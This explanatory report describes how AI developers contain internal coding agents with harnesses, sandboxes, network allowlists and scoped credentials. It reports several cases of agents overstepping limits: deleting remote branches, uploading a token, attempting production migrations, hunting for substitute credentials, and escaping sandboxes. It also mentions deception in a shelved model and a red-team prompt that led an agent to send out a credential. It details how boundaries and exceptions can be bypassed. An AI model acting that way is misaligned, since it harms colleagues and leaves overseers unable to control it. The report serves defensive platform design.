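# How AI developers design internal platforms for running coding agents safely

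## What coding agents do inside AI companies and what can go wrong

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all build such agents, and their own engineers use them on the code, computing clusters and data that go into the next generation of models. Each company has an internal platform of shared tools, machines and settings for its staff and the agents they run. The platform's design determines what an agent can reach, which of its actions need someone's approval, and which protections are on by default. An agent with too much access can do serious harm, but if the platform gives agents too little access to be useful, engineers may run them somewhere else.

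### The loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To make it act, developers wrap it in a harness, a program that supplies its instructions, tools and limits. The harness sends the model the engineer's request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool. One tool might read files, another edit them, and another run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The model responds with either a message for the engineer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model, which then produces its next call. This repeats until the model returns a final message or the harness reaches a limit.

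The model can affect the world only through tool calls, so the harness can inspect or refuse each call before it runs. This protection is limited because a single shell command can start a script that takes many further actions, and a check that examines only the command's wording will miss them. The loop also combines material from different sources into one body of text. A web page or a colleague's file appears alongside the engineer's request, and the model has no guaranteed way to tell which words carry the engineer's authority.

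### One ordinary task

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a failing test and open a change for review. Before the model receives anything, the harness loads its settings, some from the company's administrators and some from the engineer or the project folder. A platform team can already intervene at this stage. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes administrator settings for the company's coding agent, Codex, that its own staff cannot override. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes vulnerabilities, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, in which its agent Claude Code processed a project's settings before the user had said whether to trust the folder. Claude Code's designers had assumed that configuration on the local disk was safe to process before that decision.

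The agent then searches the project and reads the test and the code it checks. Claude Code allows reads without review because they don't change anything, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The agent may also be able to read the engineer's stored passwords, depending on the sandbox, an execution environment that enforces limits on which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach.

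Next the agent runs the test to see how it fails. It uses a shell command, which can do whatever the engineer's own account can do unless the platform restricts it. Suppose the test needs a software package that the machine lacks, and the agent tries to download it. A network allowlist, the list of outside addresses a sandboxed program may contact, can block the download. OpenAI's policy for its own staff allows traffic to expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

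Once the package is installed, the agent edits the faulty code. Claude Code's auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without further checks because an engineer can inspect them later through version control, which records successive versions of the code. The agent reruns the test and it passes.

The last step affects systems beyond the engineer's machine. The agent saves its work on a branch (a separate line of development), pushes the branch to a shared server and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main code. Pushing requires a credential, and the platform team can decide whether the agent uses the engineer's credential or gets one with fewer permissions. Auto mode's default rules allow pushes to the session's working branch but block pushes straight to the main code. A reviewer then accepts or rejects the pull request. The harness can log the whole sequence,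 including the original request and any approvals, for a security team to examine.

### How much of the work agents do

Companies' figures on internal AI use measure different things. AI generates 75% of new code at Google, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the fall of 2025. However, about 88% of Google's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly found that parts of AI research are becoming automated while people remain involved, and that the research process as a whole has not sped up significantly.

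Claude Tag, an agent that Anthropic staff use through Slack, lands 65% of the company's product pull requests, according to ZenML's *Building and Operating Claude Code with AI Agents at Scale* (2026), a third-party summary of a discussion with two Anthropic employees. This figure does not cover research code. Walsh's *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* (2026) gives a reported figure of 80% for the AI-written share of Claude's codebase, which measures code rather than pull requests.

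Claude Tag can monitor a channel of bug reports, open a pull request on its own and tag the engineer who last modified the code. This means it can start work on a change that no engineer requested, and everyone who can post in the channel has some influence over it. According to ZenML, designated owners must approve changes to core systems such as Claude Code itself, while less critical changes need only an automated agent's review. Anthropic removed the human review requirement one category at a time, after the automated agent had caught all the issues in that category.

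Management drives some of the growth. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* cites internal documents in which Meta aimed for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the fourth quarter of 2025. The target doesn't show how much Meta's engineers actually used agents, but it does show that a platform team may have to secure agents while the company is pushing employees to use them more.

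Agents also do work beyond writing product code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes agents at AI companies fixing research infrastructure and running experiments, while people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents at the lab control part of its computing budget and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. The lab has not disclosed how large that part is.

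A May 2026 statement from Anthropic gives some indication of what an agent could break, which these percentages do not measure. The company wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That level of access is now routine there, and Anthropic says its developers are more productive as a result.

### Four causes of a harmful action

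Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

- **Overeager action:** a step meant to help with the task that goes beyond what the user authorized. The agent might use a credential it happened to find, or delete something that was in the way.
- **Honest mistake:** the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It might take a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own.
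- **Prompt injection:** instructions planted in content an agent reads, meant to redirect it. They can sit in a file, a web page or the output of a tool.
- **Misaligned model:** the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, although it evaluates each model for it before release.

The company keeps an internal log of agents' misbehavior, and the examples it has published from that log are mundane. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. The token works much like a password for the code-hosting service, so anyone who could read it there might have been able to use it. A third agent attempted to run migrations (commands that change a database's structure) on a production database, which live services depend on.

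Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness. The label is a little loose, since a misinterpreted instruction sounds at least as much like an honest mistake. In a fuller example adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, constructed a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, when the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. Whether this was overreach or misunderstanding makes little difference for the platform, because refusing the command would have prevented the loss either way.

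The difference between permission and authorization matters more. Permission is what the system technically lets an agent do, and authorization is what the responsible person has agreed it may do. The agent that deleted the branches had permission but not authorization. Security engineers have long addressed this problem with least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. That rule would have helped in the database case if the task didn't need the production system. It helps less with the branches, because an agent tidying up branches must be able to delete some of them, and no access rule can specify which ones the user had in mind.

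Overreach often follows a failure partway through a task. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens that might work. The agent fixing the test could do the same if the server rejected its push. Anthropic considers this behavior hard to catch because each step would look like competent problem-solving.

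Google DeepMind (2026) found a similar pattern when it analyzed a million coding agent tasks. Most of the events its monitoring flagged did not stem from adversarial intent. They often came from an agent misinterpreting the user or being too eager to reach the user's goal. The finding doesn't show how often such events occur per task, and it excludes anything the monitoring missed. Still, it suggests that a platform built only to keep attackers out would miss most of the everyday problems agents cause.

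The four causes also leave out user misuse, which Anthropic's later account of its containment work counts as a separate risk. The account's examples include an employee asking an agent to get around an annoying check or to run a destructive command that the employee does not understand.

### Likelihood and damage

The usual way to combine these concerns is to treat risk as a product:

risk = likelihood of a harmful action × damage if it happens

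Anthropic uses the same two components and measures damage by the blast radius, the most damage that one failure of an agent could do. Because this is a worst case, multiplying the probability of a failure by it gives an upper limit on the expected loss, and most failures will do far less damage.

The number of harmful actions depends on how many tasks agents complete as well as how often they cause harm. If a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day and take a harmful action once in every 100,000 tasks, it should expect one such action about every ten days. If a better model halves the rate while the number of tasks doubles, the expected number of harmful actions stays the same. If the agents have meanwhile gained access to production services as well as engineers' working copies, each failure can do much more damage than before.

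According to Anthropic, better safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, but the blast radius, meaning the damage a failure could do, keeps growing as agents gain capabilities and access. Companies give agents wider access because the agents have become more reliable and because restricting them now means giving up more valuable work. A falling failure rate is therefore poor evidence that total risk is falling. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too large for release, though it expected models of similar ability to become suitable for wider release as defenses improved.

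It's also possible that the likelihood of something going wrong doesn't fall with every new model. Stronger models misread situations and make obvious errors less often than weaker ones, but they are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI caught this before release, which speaks well of its testing, but it also means that a leading developer can train a new flagship model and find that it oversteps its instructions too often to release.

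A platform team usually cannot retrain the model. It can cap the damage, and it can catch some harmful actions before they run.

### The controls an action meets

An agent's settings and the way the company issues credentials determine what access the agent has before it starts work. A default setting applies when the user chooses nothing, while a mandatory setting is fixed by an administrator and the user cannot change it. When the model proposes an action, the harness checks it against rules that allow or forbid particular commands. If the rules don't cover the action, either a person decides through an approval prompt or an automated reviewer, which is a separate model, decides in the person's place. If the action is allowed, it runs inside a sandbox if the platform provides one, and the network allowlist limits which outside addresses it can contact. A shared system that receives a request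 from the agent checks its credential. Proposed code goes through code review before it joins the main code, and monitoring uses the logs to check the agent's activity during the task or after it.

Products arrange the middle of this sequence differently. OpenAI's setup first sorts actions by whether they stay inside the sandbox. Codex works freely there, and requests to cross the boundary go to the user or an automated reviewer, except for common harmless commands that the rules already allow. Anthropic's auto mode sorts by type of action, so file reads and edits within the project pass immediately, while the reviewer examines shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. OpenAI's arrangement spares the reviewer a lot of routine work, but it depends heavily on where the platform team has drawn the sandbox's boundary. In both cases, the controls on the engineer's machine cover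 only the agents that run under them. If an engineer starts an agent on a machine without the company's settings, only the checks built into the shared systems remain.

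## Sandboxes and the limits on what an agent can reach

A sandbox limits what a program can reach while it runs. The operating system, or a layer beneath it, enforces the limits, so a sandbox can block a command that reads or deletes files outside the project folder. An engineer can also tell an agent never to touch those files, and the model will usually comply, but the instruction won't block the command if the model runs it anyway.

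Instructions, training and other measures that work through the model can strongly affect what an agent tends to do, but they don't change what it is able to do. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports a success rate of about 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7. The rate rose to 5–6% when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them. A resistant model therefore protects well against a stray malicious web page, but less well against someone who keeps trying.

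A person or an automated reviewer decides whether to approve a command before it runs, based on what it appears to do. If the command turns out to do more, it is too late to object, but the sandbox still applies because the operating system checks what the program does as it runs. In some products, however, a person can approve running a command outside the sandbox, which removes the sandbox's limits for that command.

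### Three ways to build the boundary

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel then carries out the request or rejects it. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the confined program can reach.

An operating-system sandbox uses kernel features to restrict particular programs. On macOS, the harness can start a command under Seatbelt, a built-in framework that checks the command's operations against a profile of what it may do. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap lets the command write to some folders, makes others read-only or hides them, and cuts the command off from outside networks. A separate kernel filter, seccomp, can block selected system calls. Landlock, another Linux feature, lets a program give up some of its access to files, and any program it starts inherits the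 restriction. Codex now uses bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, although "landlock" is still an alias for the command that tests the sandbox.

While working on the engineer's failing test, the agent tries to download a missing package. Claude Code starts the download command inside the sandbox, where it has no direct route to the network. The command sends its request to a proxy, a relay program that runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the requested hostname with the network allowlist. If the host is on the list, the proxy makes the connection and passes the data through. If it isn't, the command waits while a person or an automated reviewer decides whether to allow it, unless an administrator has locked the list, in which case the proxy refuses the request. If the download is allowed, the download tool can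 save the package in the project folder but can't write to a neighboring project. Scripts that the package runs during installation face the same limits, because programs inherit the sandbox of whatever started them.

This kind of sandbox starts quickly and needs no separate machine. Its main everyday drawback is that some tools stop working. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Code sandbox lists Docker, which developers use to run containers, as incompatible. Most database drivers don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. An engineer who needs these tools has to exempt them from the sandbox or do that part of the work without the agent. The security drawback is that the confined program shares the host machine's kernel, and a flaw in the kernel could let the program escape.

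A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but an ordinary container shares the host's kernel. gVisor strengthens this isolation by intercepting the program's system calls and handling most of them in its own substitute for the kernel. Malicious code would have to break out of that substitute first, and even then it would have only limited access to the host's kernel. The interception slows programs down, particularly those that make many system calls.

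Anthropic runs code for its claude.ai chat product in gVisor containers on its own servers. Each session gets a filesystem that lasts only for that session. Anthropic describes the blast radius as minimal, but the agent is also less useful because it has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files. A platform team that chose this design for engineers would need to copy each project into the container and copy the results out.

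A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor separates it from the host computer, so a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel does not directly expose the host. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends on the hypervisor and on the code that imitates hardware devices. Firecracker, a system for lightweight virtual machines, leaves out device code it doesn't need. It can start a machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, so speed and memory use are now much smaller concerns when running virtual machines on a server.

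Isolation has different drawbacks on a desktop computer. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and any failure while the machine was starting made the product unusable. The isolation also hid the agent's activity from companies' security software. In return, the user controls which folders the agent can see, and can make a folder read-only or let the agent write to it but not delete anything. Blocking deletion would be useful to anyone worried that the agent might remove too much while cleaning up files.

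### What Claude Code and Codex allow by default

The companies' documentation, Anthropic's as of October 2026 and OpenAI's as of June 2026, describes these defaults for agents on a developer's own computer:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until someone turns it on | On |
| Reading files | Nearly the whole computer, once the sandbox is on | Allowed without approval; a stricter setting exists |
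| Writing files | Project folder and a temporary folder, once the sandbox is on | Project folder and temporary folders |
| Network | No addresses allowed at first, once the sandbox is on; new ones need a decision | Off |

Claude Code relies on permission rules, approval prompts and, in auto mode, an automated reviewer when its sandbox is off. Turning the sandbox on adds limits on writing similar to those of Codex. However, Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can read credential files by default, and Claude Code has no built-in list of such files to block. Broad read access is convenient because programming tools load files from all over a machine, but it means the user or administrator must identify every secret worth protecting.

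The Claude Code sandbox confines only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, so hiding a file from shell commands does not hide it from the file-reading tool. Add-on tool servers that run on the user's machine, and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points in a session), have the user's full access. Anthropic therefore considers the built-in sandbox insufficient by itself for fully unattended work and recommends putting the whole agent process inside a container, a virtual machine or a standalone version of the sandbox software.

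A platform team also has to check what happens when the sandbox can't start. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, and on native Windows it never sandboxes them. Administrators can set the program not to start without the sandbox. Unless they do, a count of machines with the sandbox switched on will overstate how many are using it.

Codex starts with a tighter network limit. However, according to OpenAI, turning on network access gives commands unrestricted outbound access unless the user also turns on a separate filtering feature, which is off by default. An engineer who only wanted to download one package could give the agent access to the whole internet. On launch, Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, where a bad edit would be harder to reverse.

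In both products, the sandbox blocks writes to certain files, even in folders where the agent can otherwise write. Codex makes its own configuration and the project's version-control data read-only. Claude Code protects the settings and scripts it loads at startup, because a command that edited them might give the next session more access than the engineer agreed to.

File limits and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with open network access could send out any sensitive file it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access could change the system in ways that restore its network access. A platform team that relaxes one limit to get a tool working should therefore check whether the other still holds.

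### Fewer approval prompts

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but required approval before it wrote files, ran shell commands or accessed the network. Once an operating-system sandbox confined the agent's commands, they no longer each needed approval. Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

Anthropic does not specify there whether the figure covers its own staff or customers, or how the sessions with and without the sandbox compared. The figure also measures interruptions, so it does not directly show how much harm the sandbox prevented. Still, reducing prompts this way is better than having users click "always allow", because the commands that no longer trigger a prompt run inside enforced limits. More of the remaining prompts should concern steps that cross the sandbox boundary, which are the ones most worth reading.

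A sandbox can make work faster, at least for engineers whose tools work inside it, so they may adopt it more readily than other security controls, which usually slow work down. It also lets agents run unattended for long periods, and Anthropic publishes an example container with a restrictive firewall for that purpose.

### Secrets that never enter the sandbox

Anthropic's strongest argument for containment is that an agent can't send a credential anywhere if the credential never enters the sandbox. This holds whether the threat is a careless user, a model looking for an unexpected way to finish its task, or an attacker. A platform team doesn't need to predict which of these will happen, or train a model to recognize all of them.

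The argument is almost true by definition, so the hard part is meeting its conditions. The secret must not appear in any file, variable or message that the agent can read. The boundary must be in place before the agent's software acts on anything untrusted, and the agent must be unable to fetch the secret from outside. Claude Code's default read access fails the first condition on any laptop where an engineer keeps credentials in ordinary files.

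An exercise in February 2026 tested what happens when that condition fails. A researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to launch Claude Code with a harmful prompt that looked like a routine request from a colleague. The prompt led the agent to send out a credential stored on the employee's machine. Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, and the agent completed the harmful task in 24 of those runs.

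The 96% comes from one carefully written prompt, so it doesn't estimate how often such attacks succeed in general, but the gap between it and the 0.1% on the prompt injection benchmark is hard to dismiss. The model's defenses depend heavily on what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Without any judgment about the employee's intentions, limits on file access could have kept the credential out of the agent's reach, and limits on network access could have stopped the agent from sending it out.

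After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt in the company's internal Slack. A colleague pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack, so the team added a marker to the thread so they could tell if an agent picked up the text.

The condition about timing was not met in the Claude Code vulnerabilities that involved project settings, because the trust prompt appeared too late. A sandbox that starts with the agent's first command would not have helped, since the failure happened before that command. Anthropic fixed each vulnerability by waiting until the user had accepted the project before reading or acting on its settings. The company now advises developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

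An agent needs some information inside the sandbox to do its job. To fix a test, for example, it needs the source code, which may be among the most valuable things a company owns. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox doesn't protect the code, so the platform has to limit where data can go.

An outside party reported a case to Anthropic in which such a limit worked as specified and still failed. Claude Cowork's network allowlist included the address of Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. Files from a user's workspace ended up in an outsider's account at that service. The proxy let the traffic through because the destination was on the list, and its designers had assumed that any approved destination was safe.

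Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry should be understood as granting every function available at that address. On this view, a platform team that approves a code-hosting site has approved downloads and also uploads, possibly to accounts the team doesn't control. Anthropic fixed the Cowork problem by making the proxy accept only traffic that carries the session's own credential. It put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

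Allowlists are hard to maintain because even a short list of familiar domains may permit a lot. Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks connections by hostname and by default doesn't inspect encrypted contents, so Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. A company can reduce this risk by hosting its own copy of a public package registry, with uploads disabled, and approving only that copy. A proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic offers finer control, but someone has to set it up and maintain it, and it handles everything the agents send.

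An agent can misuse a credential even when the credential is kept outside the sandbox. In a common arrangement, the agent sends a request without a credential and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real one, so the agent can still do whatever the proxy allows. An agent that misreads "clean up old branches" could delete the wrong ones without leaking anything. In the web version of Claude Code, the proxy therefore checks what the agent is trying to do, including whether it is pushing only to the configured branch. The agent authenticates to the proxy with a credential of limited scope.

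### Who can grant an exception

Engineers sometimes need an agent to do something the sandbox blocks. One design, used by Claude Code, lets a trusted process outside the sandbox grant exceptions. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may try to rerun it outside. Depending on the settings, Claude Code then asks the user, passes the command to an automated reviewer or refuses. In bypass mode, which has no approval prompts or automated review, the command normally runs outside the sandbox.

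This flexibility lets engineers deal with incompatible tools without abandoning the agent. But anyone who can influence the trusted process can get around the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that either a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's approval could allow this. According to Anthropic's documentation, if an engineer has already created a rule allowing a certain command, that rule also approves running it outside the sandbox, though the engineer may have meant only to avoid repeated prompts.

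In the original version of Cowork, nobody could grant an exception during a session. The whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component outside it could exempt a command from its restrictions. Anthropic chose this design partly because of Cowork's users. Developers can usually judge whether a shell command is dangerous, but many office workers cannot, and asking them to approve one would make them responsible for a decision they lack the knowledge to make.

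Anthropic later moved the part of Cowork that communicates with the model outside the virtual machine, so that the agent could still respond if it failed to start. Code that the agent runs stays inside the virtual machine, with the same limits on files and the network, and Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal. The company also moved local add-on tool servers outside, partly because some of them need to interact with other programs on the computer. Administrators now decide which of those servers to allow, if any.

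Engineers at an AI company can judge commands better than most people, which favors allowing exceptions. But they run many agents for long stretches, and an engineer supervising several at once has less attention for each request. A reasonable compromise is to let agents request more access while the platform team, rather than the agent or a hurried user, decides which kinds of exception are available. Claude Code partly supports this by letting administrators disable retries outside the sandbox, although they then have to provide for tools that can't run inside it.

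If a tool needs to write to one more folder, Anthropic recommends adding that folder to the sandbox's permissions rather than exempting the tool from the sandbox, which would give it the user's full access. If an exempted tool runs scripts from the project folder, the exemption also covers whatever the agent has written into those scripts, which is probably much more than the engineer meant to allow.

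### Why Anthropic's own components were weaker

Anthropic found that hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp held up across its products, while flaws appeared in the software the company had built around them. The custom allowlist proxy was the component that failed in what Anthropic calls its most consequential incident.

Anthropic's explanation is that capable attackers and defenders have examined the standard components for years. Many organizations depend on these components, so people have had strong reasons to find and fix their flaws. A proxy written for one new product hasn't had that scrutiny, and even careful developers will mostly test for the failures they can imagine.

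The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully account for the approved-address case. According to Anthropic, the proxy applied its rule correctly. A mature proxy with the same rule would have let the same data out, because the mistake was assuming that checking the destination was enough. Companies often have to use custom components to express what they want to permit, which is harder to decide than whether a program may open a particular file. A well-tested product helps with ordinary programming errors, but someone still has to write the right policy.

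Anthropic's evidence also comes from its own products and from failures that it found or that others reported to it. This is a small sample, and standard components may have flaws that have not come to light there. Even with these doubts, a platform team should use established software for isolation, keep its own additions small, and spend most of its review time on those additions. Anthropic took this approach before launching code execution in claude.ai, concentrating its review on the newer parts around gVisor.

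### Very capable models

In most of the failures in this section, an agent followed instructions too readily or software trusted something too early. A boundary can work well against such failures because the agent isn't trying to get through it. When a download fails, the agent reports an error or asks for help. It is harder to contain a very capable model that treats the boundary as an obstacle to its task, as the Claude models that escaped a sandbox did.

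The strongest recent evidence comes from tests of how well models can attack networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was responding, and that the models had no internet access and started with extra access because of a setup error.

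OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. Under that framework, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

A company network contains many services, any of which might have a weakness, while a well-designed sandbox exposes very little, so the institute's result doesn't show that these models can break out of gVisor or Firecracker. It does weaken the case for trusting long-tested components, though. Developers trust these components because skilled people have searched them for flaws and fixed what they found, but a model that searches faster or more persistently may find some that they missed.

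The result is less relevant to the public's use of these models because the safeguards were disabled. It may be more relevant to an AI developer's own platform, where staff can work with models before release, possibly before all the public protections are in place. There were also no defenders, so the result doesn't show whether a security team would have noticed the models in time.

An agent can sometimes do harm outside a boundary without breaking it. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test of hacking ability in which the institute deliberately gave agents open internet access. The test was designed on the assumption that agents with broad access would keep to the assigned target, but in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. The test was unusually permissive, so that rate is a poor guide to ordinary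 coding work.

The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a separate incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents got past network restrictions. Security specialists interviewed afterward for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) said that tests of the models with the strongest hacking abilities may need environments with no outside connection.

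Few companies could run everyday coding agents that way, because the agents need current packages, shared code and a connection to the model, which usually runs elsewhere. Unlike most companies, AI developers could place the model inside the isolated environment too, but engineers would still have to bring in the code and take out the results. For routine work, a more realistic option is to replace sandboxes that share the host's kernel with virtual machines, to allow connections to very few outside addresses, and to keep out anything the task doesn't need. If a capable agent escapes anyway, the damage it can do depends on which credentials and services it can reach once outside.

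## Identity, credentials and whose authority an agent uses

When an agent sends a request, the server checks the credential that came with it and looks up what the holder of that credential may do. The server has no record of what the engineer asked the agent to do. If the agent uses the engineer's login, the server treats the agent as the engineer.

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent listed the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Claude Code's automated reviewer is designed to block this kind of deletion, because the user may have meant a different job and the one the agent picked could have belonged to someone else.

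An agent can have permission to do something without being authorized to do it. Suppose an agent uses an engineer's login, which can delete any job in the team's queue, and the engineer has agreed to the deletion of one particular job. If the agent guesses which job that is, it has permission to delete the one it picks, because the cluster will accept the command, but it lacks authorization, because the engineer didn't agree to a guess. An engineer may also authorize an agent to push a change that the agent's credential doesn't permit. This is safer at first, but the agent may respond to the refusal by seeking more permission.

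Security writing often uses these words differently. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define "authorize" as granting access to a principal, meaning any entity that can hold access rights. By that definition, the cluster had authorized the deletion. So when an access log marks a request as authorized, it shows only that the credential was sufficient.

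### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

The principle of least privilege applies to programs and users separately, which matters when an agent runs under an engineer's login. The engineer may review code one day, restart a service the next and inspect training data later in the week, so the login needs access for all three. An agent using that login gets all of that access, even if it is only fixing one failing test and needs very little of it.

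Predicting what access an agent needs is harder than it was for the programs of 1975. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, does much the same thing every time. An agent decides its steps as it goes, so the platform team has to guess what access it will need from the kind of task. The agent gets stuck partway if the team grants too little, and could misuse the excess if the team grants too much.

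Sometimes a simple rule nearly solves the problem. In the cancellation case, the cluster could let an agent cancel only jobs that its user had started. This would protect colleagues' work, although the agent could still cancel the wrong one of the user's own jobs.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a different problem, in which a program uses a privilege it legitimately needs for a purpose it was never meant to serve. The paper's example, which Hardy calls nearly true, comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

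Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler could write in that directory and let it overwrite the records.

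Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, its license and the customer who ran it, with no way to specify which to use for a particular file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the license. A platform team could make the same mistake by connecting one more system to an agent that has worked safely for months.

The problem is worse for an agent running under an engineer's login. The compiler received file names in a predictable place, whereas an agent finds requests mixed in with bug reports, web pages and colleagues' files. Every tool call it makes can carry the engineer's full authority, no matter whose words prompted it. If a stranger's bug report suggests deleting a dataset and the agent complies, the storage server receives a valid request in the engineer's name.

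Tymshare first gave the compiler a way to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and give the holder the right to use it. The customer would have given the compiler a ticket for the output file, and could have given it one for the billing file only if they already held one.

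Tickets would also have helped with "cancel my job". If the cluster had issued a ticket for each new job and required it for cancellation, the agent could not have deleted a job just by finding one with a similar name. It would have needed the ticket from whoever started that job. Few companies are likely to rebuild their internal systems this way, though, and Hardy warns that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

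### Three ways to give an agent access

A platform team can let the agent inherit the engineer's access, issue it a short-lived token for one session, or give it an identity of its own.

| | Inherited access | Session token | Own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a mistake can damage | Anything the engineer can change | Anything the token covers | Anything administrators have granted the agent |
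| Who appears in the logs | The engineer, even if the agent acted | The session, and through it the engineer | The agent; finding the requester takes another record |
| Upkeep | Very little | A service to issue tokens, and limits for each kind of task | Accounts and access rules in each connected system |

#### Inherited access

Inherited access is easy to set up because the engineer's accounts already exist, and the agent loses access when the engineer does. OpenAI adds controls on how its staff log in to Codex. It keeps the credentials for the command-line program and for connections to add-on tool servers in the operating system's keyring, a protected store for secrets. Staff must log in through ChatGPT and use the company's enterprise workspace rather than a personal account, so that the workspace's controls apply to Codex and its activity is available in the company's compliance logs.

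These measures protect the credentials and tie Codex use to the company, but they don't limit what a credential can do on another system. OpenAI also has rules about commands, and its published examples let Codex view pull requests and inspect cluster resources without approval. If those commands use the engineer's login, the cluster would also accept a deletion, so the harness has to enforce the restriction. Investigators would also need the harness's logs to tell the agent's actions from the engineer's.

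#### Session tokens

A platform that issues session tokens decides at the start of each session what the agent may do and for how long. Anthropic uses this design in Cowork, its agent for office work. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, and the virtual machine receives a token with reduced access for that session. Anthropic can revoke the token without revoking the user's own access.

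If the agent has its own token, a security team can cancel its access in an emergency while the engineer carries on working. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that withdrawing someone's access immediately can severely disrupt their work, but letting them finish may be unacceptable if the data is sensitive.

Giving a token a short lifetime helps mainly with leaks. The GitHub token that one agent uploaded to an internal cluster would have been much less useful to anyone who found it later if it had expired with the session. Expiry does little to prevent a mistaken deletion, which may take only a second, so the token's permissions must not allow that deletion.

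According to Anthropic's documentation, the proxy in the web version of Claude Code gets a similar result for GitHub, while the user's own credentials stay encrypted on Anthropic's servers. GitHub receives a broader credential than the agent has, so the proxy must enforce the agent's narrower limits correctly. The proxy is also a good place to record which session made each request.

Setting this up requires deciding what access each kind of task needs. Internal systems built around employee logins must also either accept the new tokens or sit behind a proxy.

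#### An identity of its own

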